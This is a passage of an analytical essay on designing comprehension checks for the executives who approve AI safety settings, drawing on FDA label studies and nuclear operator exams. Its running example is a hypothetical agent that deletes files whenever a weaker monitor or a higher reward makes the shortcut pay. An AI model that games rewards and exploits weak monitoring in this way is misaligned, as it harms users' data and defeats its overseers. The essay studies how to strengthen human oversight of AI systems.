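A pause in releases could cost far more, and most of the pressure would probably be over whether a result counts as a conditional pass or a failure, because only a failure stops a release. The grading rules distinguish the two with words such as "important" and "noncritical", and a company about to launch a product would have a strong reason to call a gap noncritical. Auditors the company didn't choose could resist more easily, but Bodkin and colleagues concede that today's outside evaluators mostly depend on developers to give them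 access voluntarily.

The grading would count as clear enough if two auditors, working separately, agreed at least 90% of the time. This is a weak test if nearly everyone passes, because two auditors who each passed 95% of people at random would still agree on about 90% of their grades. It would be more informative to measure how often the auditors agreed about gaps in people's understanding.

People might also prepare answers they don't understand. Short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions, which the invented team leader discovered. Contributors must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Even so, an auditor may struggle to tell whether someone already knew the material or learned it in the past two days. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the trial found hardly any gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were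 too easy. A company could get some idea by also auditing a few volunteers who had never worked on the contribution and had two days to study it. If they passed, the audit would be too easy.

### When each person knows one part

Bodkin and colleagues would let a team pass if every important question has someone on the team who can answer it, since modern AI research is too large for one person to know everything. This standard is realistic, but it can miss mistakes in how the parts fit together.

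Suppose the file-deleting agent's penalty for a deletion is 50, far above the original switch point of 4. One engineer knows the penalty, another knows that the reward for finishing a task has gone up from 10 to 100, and a third knows that the monitor now detects only half of the deletions.

| What someone takes into account | Switch point | Is a penalty of 50 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The higher reward only | 40 | Yes |
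| The weaker monitor only | 8 | Yes |
| Both changes | 80 | No |

Each engineer could answer every question about their own part. Any two of them could compare notes without finding a reason to worry, because only someone who puts all three facts together will see that the agent has gone back to deleting files. An auditor could find the problem by asking the whole team what the agent does now. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that a repository containing the answer is a resource, but that a group understands the answer only if people can connect it to what they do.

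The approver is a natural choice to put the parts together. They need to ask what else has changed, but can do this without knowing how the monitor works.

### Moving the audit to approvers

Bodkin and colleagues' audits examine builders. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* argues that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what it is about and what they will use it for, so the audits would need changes for approvers.

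| | Audit of builders | Audit of approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A piece of research or code | A decision, such as a new risk threshold |
| Who answers | The team, between them | The person who signs |
| Hardest questions | Design, code and process | Consequences, alternatives and the effect of changes |
| Timing | After the work, at short notice | Before the approval takes effect |
| If they fail | Dependent releases pause | The new setting doesn't take effect |

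Because approvers would be checked before they sign, last-minute study would no longer count as cheating. It spoils an audit of builders, which is meant to measure what they understood when they did the work. An approver who studies all night before signing is doing what the company wants, provided that the questions test more than memorisation. The company could therefore announce the date of the check weeks ahead and keep only the questions secret.

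A company may have thousands of research contributions but only a few major approvals a year, so it could check every approval instead of a random sample. Sampling might still make sense for everyday settings such as filter cut-offs.

Differences in rank would be harder to deal with. Bodkin and colleagues say that failing an audit must not harm anyone's career. This protects a junior engineer from a manager, but when a chief executive is audited, it is the auditor who needs protection. Appeals would have to go to the board or somebody else outside the executive's control. Repeated failures should also affect who decides, as Lin and colleagues suggest, even if nobody is punished.

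Otherwise, companies could reduce the check to filling in a form. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests that a checklist might include an item stating that the overseer "has received adequate training" to understand the system. A company could tick that box for every executive without testing whether any of them understands the system.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

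Researchers can't yet explain much of what happens inside a large AI model, so no one could pass a check that required a full explanation. Neither proposal requires one. Bodkin and colleagues don't grade knowledge of model internals. In the RobotCorp trial, the decision maker recorded that they knew only the role of Gemini's internal architecture, and judged that the decision depended on the model's results and not on how it produced them.

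That judgment is reasonable when other controls work regardless of what the model is doing, such as a physical limit on how hard a robot can push. It is riskier when the safety argument depends on the model's motives. In that case, the whole team could pass an audit, the approver could pass a test, and the system could still be dangerous for a reason nobody knew. Here, a comprehension check can at most make the approver say that the decision rests on something unknown.

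Warranted deference also helps less with such systems. Discussing superintelligent AI, Barrett and colleagues point out that people usually earn trust by showing competence in a field, and nobody has experience with a system that doesn't exist yet. A head of government considering the treaty might have no one to defer to.

The register's remaining option is not to decide, which isn't always cautious. If nobody signs the treaty, companies can go on building. If an approver refuses to sign a new filter cut-off, the old one stays in force, even if engineers proposed the change because the old one was missing too much. A company that lets a failed check block an approval must therefore decide in advance which setting applies in the meantime.

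## Building a check for one threshold and one penalty

A check on the misuse filter and the deletion penalty can fit on two pages. The one built here is an illustration that nobody has tried on an approver. Suppose the company wants to raise the filter's cut-off, and the penalty for deleting a file from 1 to 5, and one executive has to approve both changes.

The executive gets a briefing with the basic figures from the original examples. For the filter, these are 100 harmful requests in 1,000,000 a day, a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% now, and rates of 70% and 0.1% with the higher cut-off. For the agent, they are a reward of 10, a safe method that works 60% of the time, a shortcut that always works, and a monitor that detects every deletion. A good briefing would also explain what follows from these figures, but the engineers withhold that until the executive has answered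 the questions, because otherwise some of them would only test recall.

The executive can use the briefing and a calculator but can't ask a colleague or an AI assistant for help. They write down each answer before seeing the engineers' answers, because people who have already read an answer tend to adopt its assumptions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI models build and test, similarly has human reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's.

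### The questions

The executive begins by explaining both changes aloud to somebody who hasn't read the briefing. A good explanation would be, "More harmful requests will get through, about 30 a day instead of 10, but we'll wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones instead of 10,000. The agent will stop deleting files because the shortcut will be worth 5 to it and the safe method 6." An executive who thinks a higher cut-off means more caution might wrongly say, "The filter gets stricter, so it stops more misuse and makes fewer mistakes."

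The explanation comes first because the later questions could give parts of it away. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same order in 2018 to test a draft label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. In the FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, people first said aloud how they would use the drug on a friend, then answered questions about it.

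Four questions follow.

| Question | Model answer | Plausible wrong answer | Likely misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many of today's alarms are false? | 9,999 out of 10,089, or about 99 in 100 | "About 1%" | Confuses the share of harmless requests that the filter flags with the share of alarms that are false |
| 2. If harmful requests become ten times rarer and we keep today's cut-off, what happens to the alarms? | There are still about 10,000 false ones, but only 9 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is right | "We'll get a tenth as many" | Thinks harmful requests cause most of the alarms |
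| 3. How high must the penalty be before the agent changes method? | Above 4, because the shortcut is then worth less than the safe method | "Above 10, so that it cancels the reward" | Compares the shortcut with doing nothing |
| 4. If the monitor starts missing half the deletions, what will the agent do with a penalty of 5? | Delete files again, because the shortcut is worth 10 − 5/2 = 7.5. The penalty would have to be above 8 | "The same as before, because 5 is more than 4" | Treats 4 as a fixed fact about the agent |

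The mistake in question 4 is more dangerous than the one in question 3. A penalty above 10 would also stop the deletions, so the mistake in question 3 is at least cautious. An executive who makes the mistake in question 4 would see no reason to worry when the monitor gets worse.

### Reasons and confidence

After each answer, the examiner asks "Why do you say that?" An executive might correctly say that the penalty in question 4 would have to be above 8, but explain that "you should double everything when something breaks". The examiner can then ask about a monitor that detects 80% of deletions. The switch point is 4/0.8 = 5, but someone who doubles everything will still say 8.

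FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), a guide for drug companies, recommends asking people to explain their answers because they can guess the right one. As in the naloxone study, the check can count a correct first answer as incorrect if the person gives a wrong reason for it.

The guide also recommends letting people say "I don't know" and recording their answers word for word. It warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know the answer may pick whatever sounds responsible. "Ask the safety team" would be just as tempting to an executive. Asking the team can be the right thing to do, but the executive should have to say what they would ask.

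The executive also rates their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%, but this rating doesn't count towards passing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed those defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

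The confidence rating is still useful for deciding what to correct first. An executive who is 95% sure that a penalty of 5 will still work when the monitor fails needs correcting sooner than one who is 30% sure, because the less confident executive would probably have asked.

### The seeded error

A *seeded error* is a deliberately wrong setting placed in a comprehension check to see whether the approver rejects it. The executive reads two short memos, knowing that one, both or neither may be wrong.

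- **Memo A:** The monitor now detects 80% of deletions. We propose a penalty of 6.
- **Memo B:** Harmful requests have doubled to 200 a day. The company accepts at most 40 misses a day. We propose keeping the higher cut-off, which missed 30 a day when we introduced it.

Memo A is sound because the switch point is 5. Memo B contains the seeded error. The filter misses 30% of harmful requests, which now means 60 a day. Every statement in Memo B is true, so an executive who checked the figures one by one would approve it. Someone who rejects it because "1,000 false alarms is still too many" gets no credit, since they haven't found the error.

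The check needs the flawed memo because of the affirmation bias seen in one of the experiments on written rules. It also needs the sound memo, because otherwise an executive could pass by rejecting everything.

Other fields already test people this way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point to American airports, where software adds fake weapons to security officers' X-ray screens, and to clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the examiners already know. They propose that AI companies measure how many deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents human approvers override. Companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

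Airports use the fictitious weapons for training as well as measurement. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot one learn at once that it wasn't real, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. But screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found some of the images unconvincing because the weapons were in places too obvious for a terrorist to choose.

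A seeded penalty of −5 would be just as unconvincing. The best source of seeded errors is probably the company's own past mistakes, with the numbers changed. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so even then the results probably overstate how many real errors approvers would catch.

One seeded error also shows little about a particular person. An executive who catches 60% of such errors would pass a check with one error 60% of the time, and a check that requires catching all three errors about 22% of the time (0.6³). A company could add up the results of several checks instead of making each one longer.

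It could also slip flawed proposals into the ordinary queue of requests for approval, as airports test screeners with planted bags. This might work for filter settings that change every week, provided that the software can't put a planted setting into force and the approver is told about the test straight afterwards. It would work badly for major releases, because there are only a few a year and a convincing fake would take up many people's time.

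### Guessing and pass marks

A true/false quiz would be quicker to mark, but guessing gets people surprisingly far. There are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways to guess on five questions. One of them gets everything right and five get exactly one question wrong, so the chance of at least four correct answers is

(1 + 5) / 32 ≈ 18.8%

With four options per question, the chance falls to 1.6%. The company could also ask more questions, but a longer quiz with a higher pass mark will fail more people who know the subject well.

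| Pass mark | A guesser passes | Someone who gets 60% of questions right passes | Someone who gets 90% right fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5, true/false | 18.8% | 34% | 8% |
| 4 of 5, four options | 1.6% | 34% | 8% |
| 9 of 10, true/false | 1.1% | 5% | 26% |

Extra options stop guessers but not people who half understand. The 9-of-10 standard stops most of them too, but it also fails more than a quarter of the people who answer each question correctly 90% of the time, and a senior executive who failed that way could fairly complain.

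Open questions mostly prevent lucky guesses, since few people will guess 9,999. The illustrative check therefore has only six scored items (the four questions and the two memos). The executive has to get all six right, but gets a second try, with new numbers, at any item they miss. For question 3, the task reward could become 20 and the safe method's success rate 75%, so that the agent changes method at 5.

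Without second tries, someone who is right 90% of the time would get all six items right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). With them, the chance of eventually getting any one item right is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of passing is

0.99⁶ ≈ 94%

Someone who is right half the time would have about an 18% chance of passing (0.75⁶). These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which they usually aren't. Someone who made an arithmetic slip will probably be right the second time, but someone with a misconception will probably repeat the mistake with the new numbers, so the second try helps tell the two apart.

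The explanation has no score, but the executive can't pass until it gets the direction of both changes right.

### How two regulators set their standards

Before a drug company can sell a medicine without a prescription, the FDA sometimes requires it to show that ordinary people understand the label. The FDA's guide tells companies to set a target for each important message beforehand, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The label succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target, so a good average from a small sample isn't enough.

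In the naloxone study, the target was 90% for calling the emergency services immediately, 85% for the other steps, and 80% for knowing what the drug is for and recognising an overdose. Of 710 people, 641 (90.3%) said they would call immediately. The label still missed the 90% target because the confidence interval ran from 87.9% to 92.4%, and its lower end had to reach 90%. By a rough calculation, 92% of people would have had to answer correctly to meet the target.

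The FDA's reviewers accepted the label anyway. They thought the scoring had been strict, and 44 of the 69 people who got it wrong would have called, but not immediately. They also advised drug companies to try better wording. This was reasonable, but it shows that people can still argue about whether a result is acceptable when the target was fixed in advance. An AI company with a launch date could use similar arguments to excuse a bad result.

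The study also shows why a check should make people combine facts. At least 90% of participants got each of the first three steps right, but only 81% got all three right. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* similarly reports that people often understand more than 90% of single statements on a label but can do worse when deciding whether a medicine suits them, a decision that may depend on several statements. Memo B is hard for a similar reason, as it requires people to combine facts.

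The FDA uses its method to judge a label, not the people who read it. An AI company could use the same method to judge a briefing by giving the briefing and the check to 20 people whose jobs are similar to the approver's. If 19 pass, the pass rate is 95%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is only about 78%. If 78% of such people could pass, a sample of 20 would still produce 19 or more passes about once in 20 trials. Even 20 passes out of 20 would give a lower bound of only 86%. To show that at least 90% of such people would pass, the company would need to test 29 people and have all of them pass. Few companies have that many people approving major thresholds, so most should report "19 of 20" and avoid claiming much more.

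Nuclear power is a closer parallel for judging an individual. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, applicants for a reactor operator license answer 75 four-option questions and need 80% to pass. Applicants for a senior operator license answer 25 more and must also get at least 70% of those right. At least half the questions in each set must test more than memory. Applicants also take practical tests, including simulated emergencies, and must pass every part.

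An applicant who knew 55 of the 75 answers (about 73%) and guessed the other 20 would score 60 on average, which meets the 80% pass mark. That may be acceptable for an exam that samples a huge subject and comes with a simulator test, but it would be too low for an executive's knowledge of one cut-off, because the missing quarter could include the fact that more harmful requests will get through. The rule that applicants must pass every part is a better model than the 80% pass mark.

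In the simulator test, if an applicant notices a colleague's mistake and doesn't correct it, the examiner may also conclude that the applicant agrees with it. Likewise, an executive who spots the problem in memo B but approves the memo anyway should fail that item.

### Who writes the questions

The questions should come from someone who understands the settings but doesn't need the approval, such as an engineer from another team or one of the independent auditors that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Nuclear plants may draft their own exams, but the NRC reviews and approves them. A second opinion also helps because people who write questions about their own speciality tend to underestimate how hard the questions are. The filter's own engineers may think question 2 is trivial.

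To limit coaching, the NRC bars plant staff who know what is in an exam from teaching the applicants. It also has them sign an agreement before they see the exam and again after it is given. An AI company could do the same by having one person brief the executive and another write the questions. The person giving the briefing could explain anything about the settings but wouldn't know what the questions were. Even a small company could do this, since it needs only two people who understand the filter.

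Old questions can also leak. At most 75% of the questions in a nuclear exam can come unchanged from the existing collection, and a senior operator's exam must include at least 10 new ones written by its author. One accepted way to rework an old question is to change the conditions so that a previously wrong answer becomes correct.

Changing the numbers may not be enough to test whether an executive understands the deletion penalty, because they could memorise the formula for the switch point. It would be better to add a question they can't answer just by plugging in figures from the briefing, such as what happens if engineers give the agent another safe method that works 90% of the time. An executive who knows why the formula works can see that the agent will now compare the shortcut with the better of the two safe methods, which is worth 9, so any penalty above 1 is enough.

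### After a failure, and after a change

When the executive misses an item, an engineer explains the misconception and the examiner asks the new version. If the executive misses that too, someone who has passed the check makes the decision instead. If several executives miss the same item, the item may be flawed, as may have happened in the Toronto registry study.

While the company waits for an approval, the filter can stay at its current cut-off. Leaving the penalty at 1 would let the agent keep deleting files, so removing its permission to delete anything would be safer.

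An approval should lapse when the facts behind it change, and the company can calculate when that happens for these two settings. A penalty of 5 works only while the switch point is below 5. If nothing else changes, the monitor must detect more than 80% of deletions, and the reward for a task must stay below 12.5. The higher cut-off misses 30% of harmful requests, so if the company accepts at most 40 misses a day, it can tolerate about 133 harmful requests a day. The approver should review the setting and answer new questions about it before the company crosses any of these limits, and also when engineers retrain the filter. Similarly, the FDA may require a new study when a company proposes a substantial change to a label.

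Some repeat checks should happen even if nothing has changed, because people in the medical trials forgot part of what they learned within weeks or months. Six months seems a sensible interval for an important threshold, but no study has established it.

### Evidence and judgment

The parts of the check have very different amounts of support.

| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Testing understanding instead of asking about it | Good evidence from many consent surveys and experiments, though almost none from approvers |
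| Recording confidence without counting it | Good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to who is right |
| Asking for an explanation and correcting it | Trials of teach-back mostly found benefits, but some were small |
| Asking for reasons | The arithmetic of guessing, and FDA practice |
| Including a flawed proposal | Mixed evidence for the affirmation bias, and long use in airports and laboratories |
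| Separating the examiner from the briefer | Nuclear practice and common sense |
| Requiring all six items, with one second try | Judgment |
| Repeating the check every six months | Judgment |

The pass mark could reasonably differ between settings. For a filter that engineers can reset within an hour, a company might accept five items out of six and correct the approver's mistake on the other. For a threshold that decides whether to release a model's weights publicly, it should probably require all six and use more than one seeded error, since the company can't take the weights back.
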